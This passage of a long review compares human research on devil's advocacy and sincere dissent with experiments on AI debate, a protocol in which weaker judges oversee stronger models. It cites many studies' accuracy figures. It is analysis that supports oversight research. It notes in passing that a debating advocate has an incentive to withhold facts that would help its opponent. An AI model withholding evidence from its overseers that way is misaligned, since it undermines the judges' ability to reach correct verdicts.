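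Simko objected more broadly that participants in these experiments never debated anything. Students read two documents alone, unlike the executives at RMK Abrasives, and planners who answered a case by post had nobody to argue with. This is a fair complaint about the experiments as tests of Mason's method, but it matters much less for AI debate, because a weak judge is also an outsider who reads arguments that others wrote. The prediction tasks also had the advantage that the researchers knew the right answer and could score accuracy directly.

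These experiments differ from AI debate mainly in the quality of the opposition. The participants read material that the researchers had prepared in advance, whereas an AI advocate can read the judge's questions, adjust its attack to the judge's doubts and reply to the defence. A critique that sends a student back to the data is useful only if the student can understand the data, and an AI advocate may know far more about the subject than the judge does.

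### Groups that argue over a case

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published a comparison of all three methods in which the participants did argue. Groups of MBA students analysed a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or the consensus method. According to Simko, in the form of dialectical inquiry that Schweiger and colleagues used in this line of work, part of the group received a plan and its assumptions and answered with a counter-plan that negated those assumptions. Management educators and researchers then rated each group's final recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

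Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together, and more ready to accept their group's decisions.

Dialectical inquiry's advantage on assumptions is hard to interpret. The method requires groups to spell out their assumptions, so they will probably produce a fuller list, and a rater may reward that list even if the final decision is no better. The recommendations matter more, and the raters did not distinguish between the two conflict methods on those.

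A second experiment with the same design helps explain why the conflict groups did better. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with that of its individual members. Groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, while consensus groups did not. According to Simko, the conflict groups also did better than their best member. Arguing therefore seems to have drawn out knowledge the members already had, or led them to combine it in ways no single member had managed.

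An AI debate can lose that benefit because the advocates don't deliver the verdict. If an advocate assigned to argue that the program works notices during the exchange that it fails on "aabbb", the judge never learns of the failure. A student who noticed the same thing in a group discussion could have changed sides.

The baseline also limits what these results mean for oversight. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan showed that groups did better when they argued than when they talked until everyone could accept a decision. A supervisor instead has to compare an argument between two advocates with a report that they agree, and no group in the experiment acted as an outsider receiving such a report.

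Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-advancing middle managers who worked on strategic planning, and followed them as they gained experience with the methods. Both conflict methods again led to significantly better decisions than consensus. Managers in the conflict groups reported re-evaluating their own assumptions and recommendations more, but they accepted their group's decision less readily. The study found no differences between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, so the advantage on assumptions seen among MBA students did not reappear.

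With practice, groups made better decisions in less time, and their members became more critical of their own ideas and reacted better to the process. This happened in all three approaches, so it isn't evidence for conflict in particular. It does suggest that a single session can understate how well a procedure works. People judging an AI debate for the first time may likewise do worse than they would with practice, and an experiment that gives each judge only one or two debates would miss any improvement.

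Chanin and Simko repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game instead of the written case, which avoided relying on raters. Sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers took part. Groups using dialectical inquiry budgeted significantly more for new plant and for research and development than groups using devil's advocacy, consensus or no set method. The researchers treated this spending as a sign of long-term thinking, though a firm can also overspend on both. The samples were small, with only two groups of managers per method. Participants preferred both conflict methods to consensus, the reverse of the 1986 result, and found the structured debate exhilarating.

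Simko then ran the game with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, recording results such as return on investment and cost per unit. In a new method called "dialectical exchange", two subgroups each write a plan and then swap, so that each argues for the other's plan. Both this method and ordinary dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus. The two showed little significant difference in performance, but the groups that swapped plans perceived significantly less conflict.

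Every debater in a dialectical exchange defends a position that somebody else assigned, as an AI advocate does in an assigned debate. This did no visible harm in Simko's experiments. But each subgroup had written the plan it heard the other side defend, so it knew the plan's weaknesses and had no reason to be fooled by the defense, a protection that a weak judge lacks.

### Pooling the results

By the late 1980s there were enough experiments to pool their results statistically in a meta-analysis. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, tried to settle which method was better and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. According to Simko's summary, neither method is better than the other at introducing conflict into strategic decisions. Simko therefore left devil's advocacy out of the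 dissertation's experiments.

Schwenk's second meta-analysis, from 1990, is more useful for a supervisor who wants to know whether any opposition is better than none. In their meta-analysis of conflict in teams, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite it as evidence that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. That comparison of individuals is closer to AI debate than the group studies are.

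Fjermestad's 2019 review counted 52 studies in the fifty years since Mason's. Case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while devil's advocacy did better in the experiments. Fjermestad found that the effects depended partly on whether participants were active, building and arguing the opposing cases themselves, or passive, receiving the cases from someone else. Participants were passive in Schwenk's 1984 experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*. They read an expert's advice or watched it on videotape, with or without opposition, before proposing strategies for a company.

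This distinction probably explains part of the split. People who do the hard work of building a counter-plan may learn from it. Those who only receive one must weigh two sets of recommendations without having worked on either. A judge in an AI debate is nearly always passive in this sense, apart from any questions it asks, so the experiments on passive participants are the better guide. They give more support to ordering an advocate to criticise an answer than to ordering it to defend a rival one.

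Intelligence agencies also use devil's advocacy to check their analysts' conclusions. In a University of Pittsburgh dissertation, Coulthart reviewed research on such techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. The review also found that conflict generally tended to improve the quality of analysis. Coulthart's own experiment with 21 graduate students confirmed two other findings from the review but not the one about conflict.

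Written exchanges between people who never meet should resemble AI debate more closely than a meeting does. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, had groups discuss a case problem either face to face or through computers. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or a single expert's plan. This direct comparison favored devil's advocacy over dialectical inquiry, whereas Schwenk's 1989 meta-analysis had favored neither. Groups on computers also considered more alternatives than groups meeting face to face, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

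Fjermestad (2005), in *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, tested groups that worked entirely online over several sessions. Those using dialectical inquiry felt they had evaluated the problem in more depth than those using a consensus method, but their decisions were no more effective. Similarly, the MBA students in the 1978 prediction experiment valued conflicting advice that did not make them more accurate. Fjermestad notes that experiments on computer-mediated groups often find no difference in effectiveness, so communicating online may have hidden a real difference between the methods.

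### Problems with a best answer

Raters can judge whether a business plan looks well reasoned, but no one knows what would have happened to the company under a different plan. Researchers who need a task with a known best answer often use a hidden profile. They give some facts to every member of a team and each of the other facts to only one member, and the best option looks best only when the team combines the private facts.

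Suppose an experimenter asks three managers to choose between two sites for a factory. The experimenter tells all three the same three advantages of the northern site, but tells each manager a different two of the southern site's six advantages. Each manager therefore knows of more advantages in the north, and all three arrive at the meeting in favour of it. The experimenter has created a false consensus, since a full count would favour the southern site by six to three.

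*Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely. The teams with a devil's advocate also had more personal friction, which could make the chosen solution harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, which is when a team most needs help.

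A devil's advocate can break this sort of false consensus because the managers already have the missing facts between them. An objection to the northern site gives each manager a reason to mention what they know about the southern one. Two copies of a model that have read the same program hold no private facts, so ordering one to dissent can only make it examine the program more closely or reason differently. Advocates that have searched different documents or run different tests would be more like the three managers.

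Other group experiments also suggest that what people bring to an argument matters as much as how they argue. Wanous and Youtz gave students survival exercises in 1986 and found that more diverse groups produced more diverse solutions, which led to better decisions. Bottger and Yetton used a similar moon-survival problem and concluded in 1988 that members' knowledge of the task is central to how well a group does. For an AI protocol, these findings favour looking for advocates with different training or evidence before ordering identical ones to disagree.

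Hidden-profile experiments are also limited as evidence about forced dissent, because the experimenter arranges the facts so that teams start out leaning towards the wrong option. Researchers can therefore measure how often a devil's advocate moves a team away from a wrong consensus, but not how often one would move a team away from a right one. A supervisor needs both rates to apply the break-even rule for forced dissent described earlier.

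Suppose a devil's advocate in a hidden-profile experiment raised the share of teams that found the best option from 30% to 50%, which would be an impressive result. In the earlier example of shared errors, two advocates agreed on 88 of 100 questions and were wrong on 14 of them. The same improvement there would correct an extra 20% of the 14 wrong answers, adding 2.8 correct verdicts. If the procedure also overturned an extra 4% of the 74 right answers, it would remove almost three correct verdicts, and the whole gain would disappear.

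A related weakness of the business cases is that a company's plan nearly always has something wrong with it, so the group can use sensible criticism to improve the plan without abandoning it. There is less room for partial improvement when a program either passes or fails, or a factual answer is either true or false. If the program is correct, the best a judge can do with an attack on it is ignore it.

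### Disagreement inside real firms

Executives in actual companies disagree without a procedure requiring them to. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined data from 78 articles on strategic dissent, meaning differences among top managers in their ideas, preferences and beliefs about where the firm should go. It found that these differences had negative effects on firms, although many management scholars had expected them to improve decisions and therefore performance.

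They used a meta-analytic path analysis, which pools correlations from many studies and fits them to a proposed chain of causes. In their account, dissent damages relationships among top managers and disrupts how they exchange, discuss and integrate information, so firms fail to benefit from their managers' different perspectives.

This seems to conflict with the experiments, where both conflict methods beat consensus, because the researchers were measuring different things. A devil's advocate criticises a plan for an afternoon, under rules, and everyone knows the criticism is part of the job. Strategic dissent among executives can last for years, with budgets and careers at stake, and the executives hold the views they express. Cause and effect are also harder to separate in data from firms, because managers have more to disagree about when their company is in trouble. De Dreu and Weingart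 describe a pattern that could fit both results, in which disagreement before a discussion seems to improve a group's decision but the benefit breaks down quickly as the conflict intensifies.

The harm to relationships has little bearing on AI debate, since the two advocates don't have to keep working together afterwards. The harm to information exchange could carry over. An executive may withhold information out of distrust, whereas an advocate that gains only when its opponent loses has an incentive to withhold any fact that would help the other side. The opponent may find that fact itself, but this is less likely if the two advocates have the same blind spots.

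## Experiments comparing role-played and sincere dissent

The devil's advocates in the management experiments criticised a plan because they were told to, while the executives in real firms meant what they said. Social psychologists have compared assigned critics directly with sincere ones. Assigning a critic is the human equivalent of forcing an AI advocate to dissent, and adding someone who has already reached a different view alone corresponds to sampled disagreement.

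The Catholic Church has used both role-played and sincere dissent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who ran the best-known experiments comparing the two, recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the Church introduced a devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. It dropped the traditional position in 1983, and for Mother Teresa's case it invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had already called her a fraud.

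Hitchens presumably also made arguments that a Church official would not have made. To test whether sincerity itself matters, an experimenter therefore has to keep the arguments the same and change only what listeners believe about the speaker, as Nemeth's experiments did. Other researchers put together groups of people who really disagreed. This is closer to what an AI supervisor would do, but it doesn't separate the effect of sincerity from the effect of differences in what people say.

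### The same script with and without an assigned role

Nemeth began the first study in 1998 with three graduate students and published it in 2001 as *Improving decision making by means of dissent*. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They discussed how much compensation to award for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands, the lowest "$1 to $75,000" and the highest over $525,000. The researchers had picked a case in which everyone favoured a low award, and every participant's initial choice was below $150,000.

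Participants read messages that had in fact been written in advance. Each participant saw two colleagues agree that the award should be low. In some groups, the third colleague, B, also agreed. In others, B sincerely favoured a high award. In the rest, B argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments whether sincere or role-playing.

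Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and recorded whether the thoughts favoured the participant's position or considered both sides. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most ideas of their own and weighed both sides evenly. Those who faced the devil's advocate did not, and listed more thoughts supporting their original position than the others did.

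That study left the role-player's own opinion unknown. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether revealing it would help. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same prepared comments in every condition. In one condition, the accomplice appeared to be a sincere dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know the accomplice's own view, knew that the accomplice agreed with the majority, or knew that the accomplice believed the assigned argument. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers assessed the solutions' number and quality.

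Only participants who faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and their solutions scored higher on a measure of creativity that combined quantity and quality. Whether the group knew the role-player's own view, and what that view was, made no difference on any measure. Even a role-player known to believe the argument had less effect than someone who made the same argument unprompted.

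Two of these conditions have close equivalents in AI debate. A supervisor who orders an attack and tells the judge that the attacker had found nothing wrong is using a devil's advocate known to agree with the majority. A supervisor who finds a model that already disagrees and orders it to argue that side is using a devil's advocate known to believe the argument. If model judges react as Nemeth's participants did, the second supervisor would do better to present the original objection as the model's own view.

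Both studies measured how people thought, not whether they were right. There is no correct award for pain and suffering, and Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, question whether more creative solutions are necessarily better. A judge deciding whether to accept a program doesn't need a long list of solutions. More balanced thinking might make it easier for such a judge to abandon a consensus, whether it is false or true.

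In the earlier example of shared errors, attacks on every agreed answer left a judge who is right 80% of the time with about four fewer correct verdicts. If learning that the attacker was assigned to attack halved the judge's chance of overturning a consensus, whether right or wrong, the net loss would also halve, to about two. Disclosure would produce a gain only if it made the judge discount bad attacks much more than good ones. Nemeth's experiments can't show whether disclosure does this, because everyone who faced a dissenter in a given study read the same script.

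The experimenters invented the sincere dissenter too. The benefit came from participants' belief that someone really disagreed with them, and a supervisor could create the same belief by lying to the judge about why an advocate was objecting. But the judge would then treat the objection as evidence that a model had independently found a fault when no model had.

### Groups formed from people who disagree

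Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. The researchers formed groups of three based on which alternative each person favoured. In some groups all three members favoured the same alternative, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type used devil's advocacy. The four combinations correspond roughly to choices open to an AI supervisor.

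| Members' own views | Without a devil's advocate | With a devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | Agreement left as it is | Forced dissent |
| Some disagree | Sampled disagreement | Sampled disagreement plus an assigned critic |

The researchers measured how one-sidedly each group looked for further information. Groups that already favour an alternative tend to seek information that supports it. For example, a confident judge who could run the letter-counting program on ten strings might choose only strings such as "aaabb", which even the faulty program handles correctly. A judge with real doubts would be more likely to try "aabbb".

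Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent one-sided searches for evidence. Confidence was an important link between the kind of dissent and how people searched. Presumably, people become less sure of their own preference when they learn that a colleague has considered the same choice and decided differently, so they look harder for evidence against it. A colleague who has been asked to object gives them less reason to doubt themselves.

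The dissenters in this experiment were free to say what they liked, so they may also have had better arguments than the devil's advocates. This makes the result weaker evidence than Nemeth's that sincerity matters in itself, but better evidence that a group should look for a real dissenter. The result also doesn't show that role-play is useless. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) later cited the experiment among those in which techniques such as devil's advocacy improved group decision-making.

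Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation, people's tendency to persist with a losing course of action or even put more into it. Participants first stated individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers again formed groups of three that either agreed or disagreed, and assigned a devil's advocate to some of them. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

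One possible reason is that the assigned role made it easier for a group to discuss a disagreement that already existed. An AI supervisor might likewise benefit from adding a fault-finding critic to a debate between two models that disagree. The result is less encouraging for models that agree, since escalation fell in groups whose members already differed. Less escalation isn't always an improvement, because putting more money into a struggling project can be sensible if its prospects have improved. The researchers discuss how rational the groups' behaviour was.

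### Dissenters who are wrong

The task in the 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had a correct answer. Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates, each described by ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers showed each student only six attributes per candidate. In this arrangement, called a hidden profile, the best candidate had three good and three bad attributes on each student's sheet, and each of the others had four good and two bad.

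In a pretest, 87% of people who saw all the information chose the best candidate, compared with 11% of those who saw only one student's share. In the main experiment, each student studied the material alone and named a favourite. The experimenters then used those answers to form groups that agreed or disagreed, much as a supervisor would select model runs with different answers.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
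|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Comparison groups whose members saw all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups whose members disagreed brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 54% in groups that agreed. They also talked for almost 26 minutes on average, compared with about 15. One of the groups that agreed compared favourites and chose without mentioning any attributes.

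The 62% is the most useful figure for sampled disagreement. The student who favoured the best candidate had no more information than the other two, and could not prove at the start of the discussion that this candidate was the best. A majority vote would have rejected that student's choice whenever the other two agreed on another candidate. Yet most of these groups chose correctly. They had some help from the instructions, which stated that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member had some unique information.

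The evidence that wrong dissenters help is weaker. The difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). If one more of the groups that agreed had chosen correctly, the same test would have given *p* ≈ 0.11. In Stasser and Titus's original hidden-profile experiment (1985), groups designed to disagree chose correctly 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups designed to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that members' actual preferences matched the design in at most 15 of those 57 groups. But Brodbeck and colleagues (2002) also found that groups with a single dissenter chose correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 0% for groups that agreed.

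Dissenters who are wrong seem to help by prolonging the discussion until members mention facts the others don't know. Copies of a model that have read the same program have no such facts to share, so a wrong dissenting copy would probably help less than a wrong student did. A dissenting copy that is right could still help by giving the judge an answer and reasons that would otherwise never come up.

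Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, also used a hidden profile and found that real disagreement improved decisions in groups that had received no special training. Disagreement made members favour their own side more when they exchanged information, but made them less biased when they evaluated information individually. Decision quality depended on the individual evaluation and was unrelated to how one-sided the discussion was. If this holds for AI debate, one-sided advocates need not be a problem, as long as the disagreement leads the judge to weigh the evidence more fairly. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, however, found that discussions were less one-sided when members disagreed, so the two experiments conflict on how disagreement affects discussion.

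Role-play has had mixed results on hidden profiles. In *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, Greitemeyer and colleagues had each member of a three-person group argue for one of three alternatives, regardless of preference. Members rotated until each had argued for all three. Without rotation, someone who knew a damaging fact about alternative B but had to defend B throughout would never mention it.

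Over four tasks, groups that used this procedure discussed more information than groups that talked freely, and with practice they brought up more of the facts that only one member knew. But their decisions did not improve significantly with experience, and Klocke lists the procedure among those that failed to raise decision quality. Devil's advocacy did produce better decisions than free discussion in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, which recommends the technique only for teams with strong norms of critical thinking.

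Rotation might also help an AI debate with assigned sides, where an advocate defending a program has no reason to mention a bug. The supervisor could run the debate again with the sides swapped and show the judge both transcripts. This would double the work, and would reveal the bug only if the same advocate mentioned it when attacking the program.

### Why sincerity might matter

A sincere dissenter often knows something the others don't, or has reasoned differently. This applies to language models as much as to people, whether or not a human reads the dissent. A model run that rejects the letter-counting program on its own reached that conclusion through some line of reasoning, which may include the input "aabbb". A run told to reject it starts with the conclusion and looks for reasons. Differences in content can't explain Nemeth's results, because the scripts were identical, but they may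 explain much of the difference that Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found.

Nemeth puts more weight on courage and conviction. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she told Schlitz that the effect comes from what dissenters believe, not from the information they provide. An employee who contradicts every colleague risks being disliked, so the others may infer that the employee has a strong reason. A model run that disagrees with nineteen others risks nothing, so a person judging a debate might still be impressed by a model that sticks to its position, but would be wrong to see that as courage.

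A model judge could also treat the fact that an advocate objected voluntarily as evidence, if the supervisor explained how the objection came about. But that evidence doesn't fully explain Nemeth's results. Groups that knew the devil's advocate believed the argument had the same evidence of disagreement as groups with a sincere dissenter, yet they produced fewer solutions. Participants may not have treated the disagreement as evidence, or may have taken the role as a sign that the devil's advocate cared less.

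Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they can't persuade that person to change position. A judge in an AI debate usually isn't trying to persuade anyone, but still loses a useful signal when an advocate must hold its assigned side. If a critic that is free to change its position drops an objection after hearing the defence, the judge learns that the defence convinced a model better informed than the judge. An assigned critic has to keep objecting whether or not it is convinced, so the judge learns nothing from its persistence.

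Role-play may also reassure a group that it has checked its decision. This would fit Nemeth's finding that people who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for their original view. They may have answered the objections in their heads and become more certain. A human supervisor could make the same mistake by trusting an answer more because a critic failed to refute it, even if the critic's objections were weak. Researchers could easily test whether model judges do this by giving them identical debates, describing the critic as sincere in some and assigned in others, and comparing the verdicts with the correct answers.

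Some drawbacks of role-play depend on human relationships. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that devil's advocacy lacks authenticity and can threaten the critic's acceptance by the group. AI advocates don't need the judge to like them, so only the lack of authenticity could carry over to them.

Reviews of the research have continued to favour sincere dissent. In *Dissent as a facilitator*, Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang (2009) argue that dissenting opinions prompt people to process and exchange information more actively. In *Better Than Individuals?*, O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) conclude that dissent on balance leads to better decisions, even when the dissenter is wrong or the group doesn't value the dissenter. They add that the dissent should be authentic. Since Nemeth co-wrote that review, it isn't an independent assessment of the 2001 studies.

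### When no sincere dissenter is available

The main argument for role-play is that a group can use it when nobody disagrees. Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) point out that an organiser can create real disagreement only by choosing the group's members and knowing their views beforehand. This is usually impossible with an existing company board. Klocke also suggests that groups whose members agree may need a substitute for dissent.

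An AI supervisor can find sincere dissent more easily than the organiser of a board meeting, because it takes fairly little effort to run a model repeatedly and look for answers that disagree. So the argument for role-play applies mainly to questions on which every run gives the same answer. On those questions, the supervisor has to choose between an assigned critic and no critic, so the finding that sincere dissent works better is of little help.

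Older research on devil's advocacy is more relevant to that choice. Greitemeyer and colleagues note that in the usual experiments on such techniques, every group member received the same information, as two copies of a model would, yet role-play still improved decisions. They suggest that having to consider a problem from several perspectives may help people make better use of what they already know. An order to find fault might similarly help a model notice a bug it overlooked in a program it has already read.

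An essay in Time defends devil's advocates partly on the grounds that when criticism is routine, nobody needs to feel ashamed of receiving it or afraid of raising concerns. That helps people in an office, but a model asked to review a program doesn't need protection from embarrassment.

How much work the critic does may matter too. Nemeth told Schlitz that the investment firm Finchwood Capital, after deciding to buy a stock, requires a long memo on why the decision is wrong. The writer spends several days on it and has to defend it under questioning. Nemeth considers this about as close to sincere dissent as a group can get without an actual dissenter, and much better than ten minutes of playing devil's advocate. A supervisor could similarly give an assigned critic plenty of time and let the judge question it. But Nemeth describes the memo as useful because people at the firm rethink their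 own decision while they build the case against it. In AI debate, the critic builds the case and the judge makes the decision, so the critic would have to be allowed to tell the judge if it finds the case unconvincing.

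## AI debates with assigned sides

Most experiments on AI debate assign one advocate the right answer and the other a wrong one, which forces dissent on every question. The advocates are usually two copies of one model, which would tend to give the same answer if each chose its own, so in nearly every debate one copy argues against its own view.

The copy forced to dissent isn't always the one defending the wrong answer. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, both advocates were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the advocates, this model was right 84% of the time when it answered directly. In those debates the forced dissenter defended a wrong answer, so it did harm whenever it persuaded the judge. In the other 16%, the two copies would have agreed on a wrong answer, and the forced dissenter defended the right one. A single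 figure for judge accuracy averages over both cases, so it doesn't measure how often forced dissent rescues a judge from a false consensus or how often it talks a judge out of a correct answer.

Researchers compare debate with consultancy and, in better-designed experiments, with a judge who answers alone. If the judge does just as well alone, debate has not helped, even if it leads to better answers than consultancy.

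### Early results and the hidden text

The first experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people wrote short arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges then had 90 seconds to look through the text and choose an answer. Those who saw the arguments and the writers' supporting quotations did no better than those who saw only the quotations. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments. The two arguments did not respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without any arguments as with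 them.

Later experiments hid the story from the judge, who saw only what the advocates said and quoted. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies when the advocates were people. When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is no real difference. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then reported large gains with models as advocates.

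| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive, for example by generating up to sixteen versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges of debates became more accurate as the advocates became more persuasive, while judges of consultancies became less accurate.

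These gains are hard to apply to a supervisor deciding whether to force dissent. In a hidden-text debate, ordering an advocate to oppose an answer also brings out quotations that the judge would otherwise never see, and some of the benefit must come from those. The judge of the letter-counting program already has the whole program, so an opponent can only point to things in it. A supervisor in these experiments would also presumably have been right more often by accepting an advocate's own answer than by having a model judge the debate. Khan and colleagues report that a model with access to the full story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 76% for a model that judged the debate.

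Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, some of which relied on a text hidden from the judge. On those, most model judges did better after a debate than alone, though all did best when they could read the text. Without a hidden text, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debates and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Debate beat consultancy on the questions without a hidden text, but consultancy was at a disadvantage.

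### Contested claims and a consultant who is often wrong

Consultancy resembles ordinary use of a model, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, but few people would keep consulting an assistant that defended a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

Consultancy judges also hear only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) therefore included a "double consultancy", which gives the judge a separate case for each answer. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with a case for each answer, and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of debate's advantage came from seeing both cases, and rebuttal added a few points on the harder questions.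 A supervisor might get much of the benefit by asking one model for the best case on each side and labelling both cases as exercises, so that the judge has no reason to think anyone disagreed.

The clearest evidence of how much the consultant's assignment matters comes from a COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 34 judges who held mainstream scientific views about the disease and 34 who were sceptical of those views. The judges assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, which even someone who believes that masks work can get wrong. GPT-4o played the advocates and the consultant. It had scientific sources to cite, and the judges could question it. They gave a verdict before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

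| Judges' views | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Debate helped both groups about equally, raising their accuracy by about seven points. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. They gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

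Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for consultants who defended right and wrong answers. In their combined figures, judges were right in 84% of sessions where the consultant defended the right answer and 37% of those where it defended the wrong one, an average of 60%. If the consultant had instead chosen its own answers and been right 85% of the time, and the same two rates had held, judges would have been right 0.85 × 84% + 0.15 × 37% = 77% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. Consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right on only about 70% of the claims.

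A consultant's sincere mistakes may be harder to catch than assigned ones, because they tend to occur on difficult questions. But even if judges caught none of these mistakes, the judges would still have been right 71% of the time. So although the experiment is good evidence that an opponent protects people from a consultant who misleads them half the time, it does little to show that a supervisor should force dissent on a model that usually tells the truth.

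### People and models judging the same debates

The most detailed recent experiment relies on the advocates knowing more than the judge, instead of on hidden texts. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. One statement in each pair is true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns each of at most 100 words.

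The researchers analysed 507 human judgments across five conditions. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The researchers used these answers to recruit roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the topic. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again.

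Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and judged it alone, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. The average confidence of the consultant group still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate seems to have helped most when people started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with 61.7% to 70.2% for people who started with a true belief, though neither rise was statistically significant on its own.

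The overall gain from debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but the starting score was low. The final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance (*p* ≈ 0.18), and the consultancy group happened to start ten points higher. Two further groups read a debate before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was significant. Debate probably helps people on questions like these, but the experiment doesn't give a precise estimate of how much.

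Model judges read the same debates, and their results varied widely. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). It fell by a similar amount after consultancy. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Readers can use the percentages Carro and colleagues report to calculate how many right answers each judge abandoned and how many wrong ones it corrected.

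| Judge | Accuracy before and after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
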